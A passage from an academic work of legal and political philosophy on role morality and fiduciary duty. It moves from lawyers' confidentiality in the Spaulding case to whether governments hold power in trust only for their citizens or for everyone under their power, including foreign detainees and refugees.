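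However, friendship explains whom a person may help better than it explains what she may do to everyone else. Fried recognised this. He thought a lawyer should not lie or abuse a witness for a client, but could use an unfair legal rule to the client's advantage, because the legal system is then responsible for the unfairness. For example, a lawyer might use a filing deadline to defeat an honest creditor who sued a day late.

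The lawyers in *Spaulding* did not lie, so Fried's distinction may protect them. But a friend of Zimmerman's would surely have told him that his passenger could die. The comparison to friendship is also strained if it has to justify keeping quiet for an insurance company.

David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) attacks what he calls the adversary system excuse, in which a lawyer defends an act by saying that her role required it and that the system needs the role. Luban replies that the excuse can be no stronger than the case for the system. He thinks adversarial civil trials are worth keeping mainly because the alternatives are no better and change would be disruptive. That is enough reason to keep the trials, but it does little to justify letting a young man risk death.

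Luban allows more to criminal defence lawyers, who protect individuals against the state. Cramton and Knowles describe two lawyers in New York whose client, already charged with murder, told them that he had also killed two young women. The lawyers found the bodies and said nothing, even when a parent of one of the women asked about her. The state bar's ethics committee approved of their silence. It caused that parent terrible pain, but the women were already dead, and speaking would have exposed the client to further murder charges. The lawyers in the Minnesota case, by contrast, could have saved a life by speaking, at the cost of some insurance money.

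In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum compares lawyers with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who beheaded people for the king and then for the revolutionaries who overthrew him. Sanson could say he was carrying out sentences, not murdering anyone. Applbaum argues that an act's ordinary description still applies after a profession gives the act another name. A lawyer who misleads a jury is still deceiving people, even if she calls it advocacy. By the same reasoning, the lawyers in *Spaulding* were protecting a confidential report while also leaving David in danger.

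Some roles do change what an act is. A baseball player who steals second base is not a thief, because everyone on the field has agreed to the rules. David, by contrast, agreed at most to the risk of getting too little money when he sued, and he had no reason to think he was also risking his life. This is true even if, as a defender of the lawyers could argue, suing meant joining a contest in which his own lawyer could have demanded the neurologist's report.

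W. Bradley Wendel's *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) gives a stronger justification for the lawyer's role. Wendel argues that people disagree deeply about morality, and that the law lets them live together by settling what each may do. A lawyer who puts her own conscience above the law therefore denies her client something his fellow citizens have agreed to allow him. On this view, she should serve her client's legal entitlements rather than his interests in general, and she may not twist the law to get him more.

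On this view, the lawyers in *Spaulding* have a defence if the law of 1957 entitled their clients to keep the report secret. The trial judge thought that no rule required them to reveal it during the negotiations. But respect for law gives less guidance where the law leaves the decision to the lawyer. In 1998 the American Law Institute approved a rule under which, according to Cramton and Knowles, the lawyers could have warned David even if their clients and the insurers had refused. Under such a rule, a lawyer who keeps silent cannot claim that the law required her silence.

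None of these writers denies that a role can change which reasons a person should act on. A role can even take away a permission. Lazar recalls a Bruce Springsteen song about a policeman who lets his brother, a killer, escape to Canada. Lazar thinks a brother who was not a policeman would have been allowed to stand aside, but the policeman should have kept up the chase. A lawyer should likewise argue her client's case as well as she can without first deciding which side deserves to win.

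The claim that a role can cancel a duty to someone outside it is much more controversial. Wendel's account comes closest to supporting it, because David was a citizen under the same law as the defendants and could claim its protection too. Luban and Applbaum would say the lawyers still owed David a warning.

The lawyers might have avoided the conflict by asking Zimmerman to let them tell David, since clients can release their lawyers from confidentiality. Cramton and Knowles think lawyers should discuss such choices with their clients, especially when someone else could be seriously hurt. If Zimmerman had refused, the lawyers would have had to choose between keeping his confidence and trying to save David's life, but they could at least have resigned.

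## The argument that governments are trustees for their own citizens only

The lawyers who kept quiet about David Spaulding's aneurysm could say that they owed their loyalty to someone else. Officials often argue similarly that they hold their own people's money and power in trust, so they can't use either to be generous to other countries.

Part of this argument is right, but people have used it to support three different conclusions. The first is that a government may not give away its citizens' resources, and the second is that it may prefer its citizens when their interests conflict with those of foreigners. The third, that it may wrong foreigners whenever its citizens would gain, does not follow from the other two.

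### Hamilton on gratitude to France

In 1793, revolutionary France was at war with Britain and much of Europe, and President George Washington declared the United States neutral. Critics objected that Americans owed France gratitude for helping them win independence. Alexander Hamilton, the Secretary of the Treasury, answered them in newspaper essays signed "Pacificus".

Hamilton argued in the fourth essay, reprinted in *The Works of Alexander Hamilton*, that gratitude can require a person to sacrifice his own interests for someone who has helped him. A private person may deserve praise for this, but a government may rarely do it, because its decisions affect millions of people and most future generations. He added in a footnote that rulers "are only trustees for the happiness and interest of their nation" and may not follow "the suggestions of kindness or humanity toward others" at their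 constituents' expense.

These are two separate reasons. If generosity is wrong because so many people would bear the cost, it might be wrong even if all of them had voted for it. The objection that rulers are trustees, however, disappears once the people whose money it is agree to the gift. In the newspaper text of *Pacificus No. IV* (1793), Hamilton wrote that "a Nation" can rarely be justified in such generosity, while the collected edition has "a government". Only the later wording fits the trustee argument well, since a nation that gives away its own wealth is not a trustee for anyone, except perhaps its future members.

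Hamilton left room for some generosity. A nation could do favours that required no sacrifice or would bring a reasonable return, and it could do another country an essential good if this did itself no real harm. In November 1792 he had advised Washington to send money for food to the French colony of St. Domingo, now Haiti, where a slave revolt had left people at risk of famine. The money would count towards America's debt to France. Hamilton warned that a future French government might refuse to count it, but he still recommended an extra $40,000 or so to begin with.

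Hamilton thought a government, as trustee for its citizens, could refuse France a favour but could not cheat it. He called the obligations of faith and justice between nations absolute, and he wanted nations to follow their own interests only "as far as justice and good faith permit".

How much this protects foreigners depends on who decides what good faith requires. The United States had guaranteed France's possessions in America by treaty. In the previous essay, Hamilton argued that good faith did not oblige a country of at most four million people, with no navy, to run such an extreme risk to defend them. He may have been right, but a French reader could have suspected that American interests had influenced his view of what good faith required.

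### Kennan's comparison with lawyers and doctors

The American diplomat and historian George Kennan gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985). He thought his country moralised too much about other governments. "Government is an agent, not a principal," he wrote, and its main duty is to the interests of the society it represents. He took these interests to be military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. He argued that a government should not act on the moral impulses of some of its citizens, just as a lawyer or doctor should not intrude on the conscience of a client or patient.

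Kennan found some of the conduct of the South African police odious, and he thought that private citizens, private organisations and the press could say what they liked about it. Megarry drew a similar line between the pension trustees' own investments and the miners' fund.

In the legal sense, Kennan's government is closer to a trustee than to an agent. If a government were its voters' agent, it would have to send famine relief when they clearly told it to. Kennan's government looks after its people's interests, whatever some of them feel about the rest of the world.

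He also wrote that a nation's basic needs "have no moral quality", and that a government needs no moral justification for trying to meet them. It's plausible that the needs themselves have no moral quality, but that doesn't justify every way of meeting them. A patient's need for a kidney has no moral quality either, but his doctor may not take one from another patient without consent.

Kennan accepted limits of this kind. He thought a government could be morally reproached for treating other countries' security needs as less legitimate than its own. He also thought many of the strongest moral duties are prohibitions, like those in the Ten Commandments. After the Second World War he supported creating an American service for secret operations abroad, but by 1985 he regretted it, although he still allowed for rare exceptions. However, his main reasons were that such operations conflicted with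 American traditions and damaged American diplomacy. He did not base his argument on the rights of the foreigners they affected.

### A ship full of grain

Suppose the harvest fails in two neighbouring countries. The first country's government has barely enough grain in reserve to feed its own people until spring, and it refuses to give any to the second. When a merchant offers a shipload of grain for sale, the first government outbids the second. The second government then buys and pays for another shipload, and one of the first country's admirals offers to seize the ship on its way into port.

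An argument for accepting the admiral's offer might go like this:

1. A government holds its money and power in trust for its citizens.
2. A trustee must use what she holds for her beneficiaries and for nobody else.
3. Foreigners are not beneficiaries.
4. The government must therefore choose its citizens' interests over those of foreigners.
5. Seizing the ship would serve its citizens' interests.
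6. The government may therefore seize the ship, and perhaps it must.

Some theorists reject the third step, because they count foreigners as beneficiaries too. But the argument fails even if they are wrong.

"Choose its citizens' interests" can mean two things. It can mean that the government should favour its citizens when it uses powers and property it rightfully has. That follows from the duty of loyalty, and it explains why the government may keep the reserve and outbid its neighbour. It can also mean that the government may do anything that favours its citizens. The argument needs this second meaning to justify seizing the ship, but no trustee has such a wide power.

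A great-uncle who looks after savings left for his grandnephew's education may not give the money to the child next door, even if she needs it more. If both children want the last place at a good school, he may pay for extra lessons to help his grandnephew win it, but he may not steal the other child's school fees. The trust gives him power only over the boy's money, and only for the boy's benefit. He may not give that money away because it isn't his, and the girl's fees aren't his either.

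The grain on the ship belongs to the neighbouring country in the same way. If the no-greater-authority argument is sound, the citizens could not have given their government a right to seize it.

A defender of the seizure could reply that the comparison with private trustees fails. A trustee stays off the neighbour's field because the law of trespass applies to both of them and a court will enforce it, whereas no court can reliably stop a navy. But a wrong doesn't become permissible because weak enforcement makes it easier to get away with. A trustee who drives across the field of someone too poor to sue, for example, is still trespassing.

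If its own people were starving, the government could also plead necessity, as the crew of the *Reynolds* did when they used the dock to save their ship. The government's plea would be weaker than the crew's, because the neighbour's people need the grain just as badly. It also has little to do with loyalty, since a starving man with no one to look after could make the same plea.

Preferring citizens is more controversial when the stakes are unequal. Trust law does not forbid a government from outbidding its neighbour for food so that its own people can have cake while the neighbour's people starve. But lawyers developed that law mostly to protect beneficiaries from their trustees, and it would be surprising if it also settled how much one country may buy when another is starving.

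### Fiduciary realism

Many political leaders and theorists have made stronger claims than Hamilton or Kennan did. Allen Buchanan's *In the national interest* (2005) defines the *Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis* as the view that the national interest alone should always determine a state's foreign policy. Buchanan quotes Hans Morgenthau, an influential theorist of international relations, who called the national interest "the one guiding star" of foreign policy. On Buchanan's charitable reading, the thesis allows other considerations to guide a decision that does not affect the national interest at all.

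He also considers a weaker view, that a state is always permitted to act on its national interest alone. Parsons (2007) points out in *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan* that even this view would allow a powerful country to attack a peaceful and much weaker one if it would gain from the war.

Buchanan calls one defence of these views *fiduciary realism*. It combines the claim that leaders' overriding duty is to maximise the national interest with a picture of world politics taken from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. On this picture, no world government can enforce peaceful cooperation, states are roughly equal in power, and each cares mainly about survival. Each state's rational course is therefore to dominate others before they dominate it, and moral rules do not apply.

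Buchanan objects to this picture, in Parsons's summary, because states do cooperate when military security is not at stake. They trade technology, for example, and their aims change under pressure from citizens, companies and other governments. Many states are also far from equal in power. A small island state can't hope to dominate the United States, and the United States doesn't need to conquer the island to survive.

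Fiduciary realism combines a claim about leaders' duties with the Hobbesian claim that moral rules do not apply between states. The first claim explains why leaders should serve their own people, but it doesn't show that foreigners have no rights against them, just as a lawyer's duty to her client doesn't show that witnesses have no rights against her. The denial of foreigners' rights depends on the Hobbesian claim. If that claim were true, even a dictator who served only himself could seize the grain ship, and a loyal government would need no special excuse. But if moral rules do apply between states, a government's loyalty to its citizens does not cancel them.

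A realist can answer that a leader who keeps the rules while others break them may get her own people killed. That risk is a good reason for her to stay armed and be careful about whom she trusts. It also gives a government more freedom in dealing with a country that threatens it, but the neighbour in the example has only bought some grain and poses no threat.

Buchanan has another objection, about generosity rather than wrongdoing. Under fiduciary realism, a government would have to put a slight further gain for its own very rich country ahead of a great improvement in the lives of the world's poorest people. Hamilton's rule is less extreme, because he allowed a nation to do others an essential good when it suffered no real detriment. But he would still have forbidden a government to accept even a modest real loss, however much good the sacrifice did abroad.

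### The state as a club for its members

Buchanan thinks the deeper mistake is the view that a state is "a discretionary association for the mutual advantage of its members", which he attacked in a 1999 article. On this view, people set up a state, like a club, to benefit themselves, and its officers would betray them by spending its funds on outsiders.

Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, reconstructs the objection. If states exist only for their members' benefit, they should aim only at that benefit. But states are sometimes morally required to send soldiers to stop a genocide abroad, even when their own citizens gain nothing by it, so the theory must be false. Buchanan argues that a democratic version, which tells a government to do whatever its citizens vote for, also fails. It would permit a rescue if voters wanted one, but it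 implies that nothing would be wrong if the voters of every country always refused.

Arvan replies that the best-known theories of this kind do not require states to care only about their members. Locke thought that everyone has a duty to protect the rights of all humankind, and that charity gives a person in extreme want a claim to part of another's plenty. People already have these duties when they form a state. Rawls similarly required states to respect and promote basic human rights everywhere.

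Arvan distinguishes a state's ability to justify itself to its own members from its ability to justify itself to everyone else. Foreigners can demand only that a state do its part for their human rights, while its citizens can also demand such things as voting rights and a fair distribution of income. He thinks Buchanan's theory, which makes legitimacy depend on human rights, misses this difference.

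This is a good defence of Locke and Rawls, but Arvan gives up the view Buchanan was mainly attacking. He agrees that a state that cared only about its citizens probably could not be justified by appeal to interests all people share. Neither he nor Buchanan would let a government treat foreigners as if they did not count.

Locke's view of charity also suggests a reply to Hamilton that stays within the law of trusts. A trustee who pays a debt that the trust properly owes is not giving away her beneficiaries' money. If citizens owe some help to people in extreme want, a government that sends grain may be paying its citizens' debt. Hamilton's ban on gifts would then apply only to aid beyond what the citizens owe. Someone who thinks citizens owe foreigners nothing except to leave them alone would still call all of the aid a gift.

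### Citizens who have not agreed to the sacrifice

The best reply to Buchanan is that citizens have not consented to make sacrifices for foreigners. A woman who gives half her savings to famine relief is spending her own money, but a government that sends aid abroad takes the money from taxpayers who can't refuse. If it sends an army, some soldiers who enlisted to defend their own country may die defending foreigners. Buchanan himself, in *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, treats the decision to fight a war for foreigners as especially serious and problematic for the state that fights it.

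Goldsmith (2003), in *Liberal democracy and cosmopolitan duty*, argues that dependence on voters and constitutional hurdles limit a democracy's duty to join treaties that leave its own people worse off, or to fight costly wars to protect foreigners. Some philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum, think that duties to help the whole world are too demanding for individuals, and that governments should carry them out instead. But democratic governments need votes from those same individuals, and constitutional hurdles make costly help harder still. Goldsmith doesn't claim that states never act for others or that they have no moral responsibilities.

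Goldsmith is persuasive about what democracies are likely to do. It is less clear that voters' reluctance reduces what democracies ought to do, since people can be unwilling to give help they could easily afford. Requiring each taxpayer's consent is also a demanding test for public spending. A pacifist pays for the army and a childless man pays for schools, and few people think the government betrays either of them. If a majority votes for famine relief, the outvoted taxpayers have much the same complaint as the pacifist. A defender of the trustee argument can say that armies and schools at least aim to benefit the taxpayers' own society. This difference is real and supports keeping foreign aid within limits that voters have approved.

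The citizens' lack of consent does not justify seizing the ship. Citizens make a sacrifice when they give up something they are entitled to. If their government turns down the admiral's offer, they may go hungry, but they have not given up any grain of their own. The government does not need their permission to leave the neighbour's ship alone.

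## Governments as trustees for everyone under their power

The argument for seizing the grain ship relied on the premise that foreigners are not among a government's beneficiaries. Law professors Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle think this premise is often false. They defend a version of *public fiduciary theory*, the view that a government holds its power as a fiduciary. In their version, a state is a trustee for everyone under its power, and a foreigner in one of its prisons is as much under its power as any citizen.

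If they are right, a government can turn third parties into beneficiaries by taking control of them. The crew of the grain ship are outsiders to the first country while at sea. Once the admiral's sailors lock them below deck, the admiral's government owes them duties like those a trustee owes a beneficiary.

### Why power over people might bring duties to them

Suppose two neighbours disagree about where their gardens meet. Neither may settle it by putting up a fence and ordering the other to respect it, even if the fence is in the right place, because equals have no authority to dictate terms to each other. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018), in *The Internal Morality of International Law*, call this the prohibition on unilateralism. They think it explains why people need a state, whose laws and courts can bind both neighbours.

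The prohibition also applies between states, which are legally equal and should settle their disputes by negotiation or before an impartial judge. That rules out seizing the grain ship, even if the neighbouring people are nobody's beneficiaries.

But a state strong enough to impose a boundary on two neighbours could also take both gardens. Many people can't leave its territory, and hardly anyone who stays can resist its police. Theories that base this power on consent have trouble justifying its use on people who haven't consented, as Locke did with the man who voted against the tax. *Sovereignty's Promise* (Fox-Decent, 2012) asks how a state can legitimately coerce such people. It describes the state as a "public agent of necessity" and derives the state's duties from the fact that nobody can resist its power.

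In *YJIL Symposium*, an online discussion of one of their articles, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009) use parents as the model for government. They start from Immanuel Kant's view that children have an innate right to their parents' care. A four-year-old girl did not ask to be born or choose who would bring her up. Her parents may still decide when she goes to bed, but they have that authority for her sake, not their own.

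Fox-Decent and Criddle apply the same reasoning to states. They describe a "fiduciary principle" under which international law lets a state hold public power only if it uses that power in the name of, or on behalf of, every person subject to it. A tourist arrested abroad can't vote in that country, but she can no more refuse to go with the police than a local can. The state owes her the same duty it owes locals, because the duty comes from its power over her and not from membership in the state.

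Locke would also say the police may not torture her, but his reason would be that citizens had no right to torture people and so could not give the government one. The fiduciary theory bases the prohibition on what the state owes her.

Fox-Decent and Criddle are concerned with entrusted power, which the holder claims a right to use. A state that imprisons someone claims such a right, and on their theory it has that right only if it holds the power for the prisoner's sake as well as everyone else's. Power alone doesn't make anyone a trustee. A kidnapper has complete power over his victim, but his duty is simply to let her go.

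### Human rights

Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009), in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, derive human rights from two requirements, both based on a Kantian idea that people can choose their own purposes.

*Non-instrumentalization* means that a state must not use anyone merely as a means to its own ends. A prison that tests a drug on inmates without asking them breaks this rule. *Non-domination* means that nobody should be subject to another's arbitrary will. Suppose a prison governor may cancel family visits whenever he likes. If he is kind and never does it, he has not used anyone, but the prisoners still depend on his goodwill. They need rules that limit what he can do and someone they can complain to.

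On this account, human rights are what people can claim from a state because it has power over them, rather than timeless natural rights they would have without any state. Together, these rights amount to equal security under the rule of law.

A state may limit most of these rights if it can justify the limits to the people affected. A law that makes tobacco companies print health warnings restricts their freedom of expression, but a government can plausibly say that it acts on behalf of everyone, including the people who run those companies. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, describe how courts usually examine such limits. If a judge finds that the state has infringed a right, the state must show that the infringement had a public purpose and was proportionate to it. International courts generally leave states some room for judgement and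 examine the reasons they give, not whether they found the best possible policy.

### Absolute prohibitions

Some acts allow no such justification. A *peremptory norm*, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of international law that no state may set aside, such as the prohibitions on genocide, slavery, apartheid and torture. Fox-Decent and Criddle explain these norms by asking whether a state could intelligibly claim to act on behalf of the people who suffer the act. A government can claim to act on behalf of a taxpayer, and perhaps of a burglar it sends to prison, but not of people it is trying to exterminate. They conclude that an official order to commit such an act creates no legal powers or duties. The order is invalid from the start, like the term in the grandmother's will about bribing an admissions officer.

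They also compare these prohibitions with two strict rules of private law. A trustee who buys trust property for herself without the beneficiary's consent breaches her duty, even if she pays a fair price and means well. She must also hand over any profit she makes without permission. Courts don't ask how carefully she deliberated. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because no population can consent to genocide the way a beneficiary can consent to a trustee's conflict of interest.

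Courts have often distinguished torture from other cruel treatment by how much the victim suffers. *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* cites a 2004 judgment from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that took this approach, but Fox-Decent and Criddle prefer to define torture by its purpose. On their definition, a state tortures someone when it deliberately makes him suffer to break his will and force him to serve an end he doesn't share.

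Gowder (2018) offers a counterexample in *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law*. A judge orders a witness to reveal information and, when she refuses, jails her until she complies. He deliberately makes her suffer so that she will serve an end she rejects, but nobody calls that torture. Fox-Decent and Criddle could reply that jail puts pressure on her will without breaking it. Gowder thinks they would then have to explain what breaking a will is and why it is especially wrong, which would commit them to a fuller account of human autonomy than they want to give.

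The idea of acting on someone's behalf helps a little here. The witness benefits from living under courts that can make people testify, so a judge might say that he uses this power for her too. But a defender of torture could say the same about a rule letting police torture anyone who knew where a bomb was, since the rule might one day save the tortured person's own life. To exclude that rule, Fox-Decent and Criddle need the separate claim that torture uses a person in a way no benefit to him could excuse.

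Gowder suggests a more practical argument. A state that tortures must employ torturers, and officials who have learned to ignore suffering are unlikely to treat anyone else under their control as they should. This gives a state a strong reason never to start, but the argument depends on how officials behave and wouldn't show that a single secret act of torture wrongs its victim.

### A foreigner in detention

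Suppose an army captures a suspected terrorist abroad and holds him at an overseas base. He has never set foot in the country holding him. Fox-Decent and Criddle think the country must still treat him humanely and give him due process, because otherwise it could not credibly claim to be detaining him on his behalf.

The detainee would probably be surprised to hear that the state was detaining him on his behalf. They explain that the state has to act as a trustee for humanity, under minimum legal protections that cover him too. A fair system for detaining dangerous people serves everyone, and it can serve even the person it is holding, provided that it would release him if the evidence turned out to be bad.

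If the detainee is a beneficiary, his captors must keep his interests in mind as well as avoid wronging him. That means feeding him, treating his illnesses, hearing his side and reconsidering whether they still need to hold him. An outsider can usually demand only that other people not wrong him. Beating him would be a wrong even if nobody were his trustee, and locking him up would normally be a tort unless the law gave some privilege to do it.

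### A migrant at the border

Border guards turn back a woman who has fled persecution. Their government could say that it has never had power over her and is only asking her to stay away.

Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that the border itself is an exercise of power. International law divides nearly all the land on earth among states. If every state could refuse a refugee, she would be trespassing wherever she stood, and nobody could say the division was made on behalf of humanity, because it would leave her out. States may therefore keep their territories only if they share in protecting people driven from their own countries. They may not send a refugee back to persecution, and Fox-Decent and Criddle want lawyers to treat that duty as peremptory.

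This is one of the theory's more original parts, but a rival explanation uses only property law. *The Private Law State* (Davis, 2018) suggests that a state might be more like the owner of its territory than its trustee. An owner may usually keep people out for her own reasons, but not always in an emergency. In 2016, a Massachusetts court decided that a homeless man charged with trespassing could plead necessity. On this view, necessity allows the refugee to enter, just as it allowed the Ploofs to tie up their boat at a stranger's dock.

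The trustee theory explains both why the country a refugee reaches should let her in and why a distant country, which no refugee can reach on foot, should take a share of the refugees or pay towards their care. Necessity explains the first duty but is less good at explaining the second.

The two views differ more over a migrant who is merely looking for a better job. If the state is like an owner, it owes her no explanation for refusing her entry. In a later essay that Davis discusses, Fox-Decent argues that a state owes peaceful migrants a justification whenever it shuts them out. This duty would not require states to admit everyone, but it would still greatly change how most countries run their borders.

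### A person harmed abroad

An armed group attacks a government and then hides near a village in another country. The government fires a missile at the group. Has the government taken power over a farmer who lives nearby?

Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that a government that uses force inside another country, without being at war with it, temporarily does the work of the local state and so takes on that state's duty to respect the farmer's right to life. In their view, it should be ready to show publicly that it used the least harmful means available and that any harm to civilians was no greater than strictly necessary. These standards are stricter than the ordinary laws of war.

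Two other lawyers, Kimberley Trapp and Edmund Robinson, object that it is unrealistic to treat the attacking government as a substitute ruler, and that the laws of war already strike a better balance between that government's own people and the local population. Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that American forces have used such rules against insurgents and terrorists, which shows that armies can follow them. They accept that international law does not yet clearly require these rules.

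Their reply shows that the standards are workable, but it doesn't show that the government is the farmer's trustee. It has not made laws for him or offered him its courts, and it may never deal with him again. He has a strong complaint if it kills him carelessly, but he would have the same complaint against a private smuggler who did so.

Gowder raises a related difficulty about wars fought to rescue people. Almost any such war will kill some innocent civilians, and he asks why it does not use them merely as a means, as the firebombing of Dresden arguably did. Fox-Decent told him that a state intervening to stop a massacre can plausibly be acting on behalf of even the civilians it harms. Gowder was not fully convinced. He says that a state that shot him to save a hundred other people would hardly be acting on his behalf.

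Both may be right. If everyone in a village faces a massacre, a rescue could make each of them safer, so each has a reason to want it even though nobody knows beforehand whom the rescue will kill. The farmer has no such reason to want a missile strike that protects only people in the attacker's own country.

Cross-border pollution takes the theory further from its starting point. Suppose a government licenses a chemical plant on a river, and the waste poisons fish that people in the next country catch for a living. The government doesn't police those people or give them orders. But Davis quotes a premise from Criddle and Fox-Decent's 2016 book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* that would cover the case. Under that premise, a state may not unilaterally set policies whose side effects damage the rights or just claims of foreigners.

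If every serious effect on people counted as power over them, governments would have almost no third parties left, and they would owe the losers an account of every hard bargain. The fishermen's livelihood depends on the will of officials they can't influence, which sounds like domination, but the hungry people whose government was outbid for the first shipload of grain were in the same position. The theory is clearest when a state governs someone, and what a state owes to people it affects without governing them is a separate question.

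### Whether a state can be loyal

In *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob doubt that the theory fits international law at all. They argue that a fiduciary's duties differ from other legal duties in three ways. The duties govern how she thinks as well as what she does. She must act because the beneficiary's interests matter to her in themselves, and she must keep looking for new information about those interests. Leib and Galoob think that judges have duties of this kind and that government agencies may have them too. But they see human rights law as mostly concerned with what states do, whatever their motives.

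Leib and Galoob imagine a country that refuses to extradite anyone to a second country, only because it wants to please a third. Its officials don't know that the second country tortures its prisoners, so the policy protects people from torture only by luck. Leib and Galoob say that the country has plainly not violated human rights law, but that a fiduciary in its place would have breached its duty, because it never thought about the people it was protecting.

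Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that this misdescribes private fiduciaries. A trustee may serve her beneficiary because they share a religion, because she is afraid of being sued, or because she hopes to go to heaven. The law accepts any of these motives as long as she does the job with proper regard for the beneficiary's interests. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that Leib and Galoob have applied a standard that suits friendship to an office. Someone who acts only to avoid a lawsuit may be a good trustee, even though the same motive would make her a poor friend.

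This is mostly persuasive. English judges do ask what purpose a trustee used her power for, but a trustee who sells land to pay for the children's schooling has a proper purpose whether she acts out of love or fear.

Galoob and Leib also thought that hedge fund managers who leave investment decisions to a computer program would be disloyal, even if they had no conflict of interest and took no improper profit. Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that firms commonly trade by algorithm, and say they know of no case in which a court found this disloyal.

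They also think the extradition example gets human rights law wrong. A country must not send people to a place if there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture there. The officials in the example had no such grounds, so the law did not require them to refuse, and their reasons for refusing don't matter.

Human rights law sometimes examines how officials reach their decisions. In *Suresh* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for a man who said he would face torture if Canada deported him, because the government had not told him enough about its case for him to answer it. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), the United Nations Committee Against Torture held that a country can break the rule against deporting people to face torture even if nobody then tortures the person it deports, so a state can wrong someone by putting him in serious danger.

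These cases weaken Leib and Galoob's claim that the two kinds of law are incompatible. They don't prove that states are fiduciaries, since the criminal law also punishes people for reckless acts that happen to hurt nobody. A government of a hundred thousand officials can be loyal if loyalty requires decisions that take people's interests into account and reasons that a court can test, but hardly if it requires pure motives.

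### Beneficiaries whose interests conflict

A trustee with several beneficiaries can be loyal to all of them by choosing impartially. On this theory, a state's beneficiaries include both a suspected bomber and the passengers on the train he may want to blow up, so it can't pursue the interests of both single-mindedly.

Davis observes that when a fiduciary's beneficiaries are divided, her duty of loyalty shrinks to a duty of *due regard* for each of them. Fox-Decent and Criddle accept a similar view and split the duty into three parts. *Integrity* forbids officials from acting corruptly or ruling on behalf of a favoured group. *Formal moral equality* requires them to treat like cases alike. *Solicitude* requires them to give due regard to everyone's legitimate interests.

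If a ferry docks with a dangerous infection on board, the government has to decide what to do with the passengers, some of whom are foreigners. Integrity rules out letting a minister's cousin go home early. Equality rules out confining foreigners while releasing equally infectious citizens. Solicitude means officials should provide food and doctors, and release the passengers as soon as it is safe.

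Those are real constraints, and many governments have broken them. But they don't determine how long the quarantine should last if a twelfth day would make the city only slightly safer. They also leave unclear who should get the last ten doses of medicine if both citizens and foreigners need them, because it's uncertain whether a citizen and a foreigner with the same fever count as like cases.

Fox-Decent and Criddle say that international law requires states to balance their duties to their own people against their duties to foreigners. In later work, as Davis describes it, they distinguish a state's first-order duties to its citizens from its second-order duties to humanity. This distinction allows a state to do more for its citizens while still taking foreigners into account, but it doesn't specify how much more.

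Gowder doubts that the ban on using people merely as a means can fill this gap. Politics constantly trades some people's interests against others', and judges usually deal with such trades by asking whether the harm is proportionate to the benefit. That is a matter of degree, but whether someone is being used merely as a means seems to be a yes-or-no question. He thinks non-domination is more useful because it requires whoever makes the trade to answer to the people who may lose by it. The ferry passengers could then insist on an independent review of their quarantine, even if the theory doesn't settle whether eleven days or twelve is right.

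### How much private law can settle

Davis sympathizes with the theory's moral aims but doubts that the law of trusts and companies can support its conclusions. In his view, detailed rules from private law would give definite answers but often don't suit governments. General ideas such as loyalty suit them better, but he thinks people can draw opposite conclusions from those ideas.

The US Supreme Court has declined to apply a rule of private trust law to the federal government even where the government holds property in trust for Native American tribes, which is where private trust law should fit a government best. The Jicarilla Apache Nation sued over the management of its trust and relied on a private beneficiary's right to information. In 2011 the Court refused to apply that rule to the government, saying that the government had public responsibilities that a private trustee does not.

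General ideas about fiduciaries are no more decisive. Some scholars compare politicians who redraw their own electoral districts with company directors who vote on deals that benefit themselves. Davis asks whether such a politician is a fiduciary for the people who voted for her, her whole district, her state or the nation. Calling her a fiduciary does not settle which. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, which builds on Davis's earlier work, makes a similar complaint about reading the US Constitution as a fiduciary document, and warns that an argument this malleable is too convenient.

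Even the comparison with parents is disputable. Canadian law treats parents as their children's fiduciaries, but a Connecticut court held in 1984 that parenthood alone does not create a fiduciary relationship.

Davis's most important objection concerns foreigners. Company directors have enormous power over their workers and the towns around their factories, yet American law generally gives them fiduciary duties only to shareholders. Private law therefore does not show that power over people makes them beneficiaries. A state could owe fiduciary duties only to its citizens, as Hamilton thought, and still be a fiduciary in the ordinary sense.

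Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never meant to copy private law or to deduce states' duties from the word "fiduciary". They start from existing rules of international law, such as those on human rights and on recognising new states, and look for the principles that best explain and justify them. They argue that these principles are non-domination and non-instrumentalization, and that the same concerns underlie private fiduciary law.

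This is a fair answer, but the argument now depends on the premise that no one should live at the mercy of another's arbitrary will. Someone who accepts that premise has good reason to think that a state owes something to the foreigners it imprisons. No rule of trust law refutes the view that governments should serve only their citizens, although anyone who holds it still has to explain why the citizens' interests would justify wronging a prisoner.

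Being a beneficiary also has a drawback, since a trustee manages her beneficiaries' affairs, while a third party can at least ask to be left alone. European empires described themselves as guardians of the peoples they conquered. Davis notes that the sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that Indigenous peoples had natural rights to their land, but found the idea of trusteeship flexible enough to justify Spain's taking it. If having power over people is enough to make a ruler their trustee, the theory might seem to treat every successful conqueror as a legitimate one.

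Fox-Decent and Criddle can answer part of this objection. A conqueror violates the prohibition on unilateralism when he dictates terms to another people, even before he starts to govern them, and they agree with Davis that treating those people well afterwards may not be enough to make his rule legitimate. However, they don't say how long that wrong lasts, and many existing states took much of their land by force.

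## What a state owes to foreigners affected by its decisions

The fishermen downstream of the foreign chemical plant don't live under the government that licensed it, so their claims are hard to base on that government's power over them.

Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, argues in his article *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that a government is a trustee for its own people and also, to a smaller extent, for everyone else its decisions affect. An older and narrower rule of international law forbids states from causing serious harm across a border.

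### Two hundred families in one building

Benvenisti writes that a sovereign state used to be like a large estate, cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but is now more like a small apartment in a crowded high-rise where two hundred families live and none can move out. He gives three reasons why each state should consider how it affects the others.

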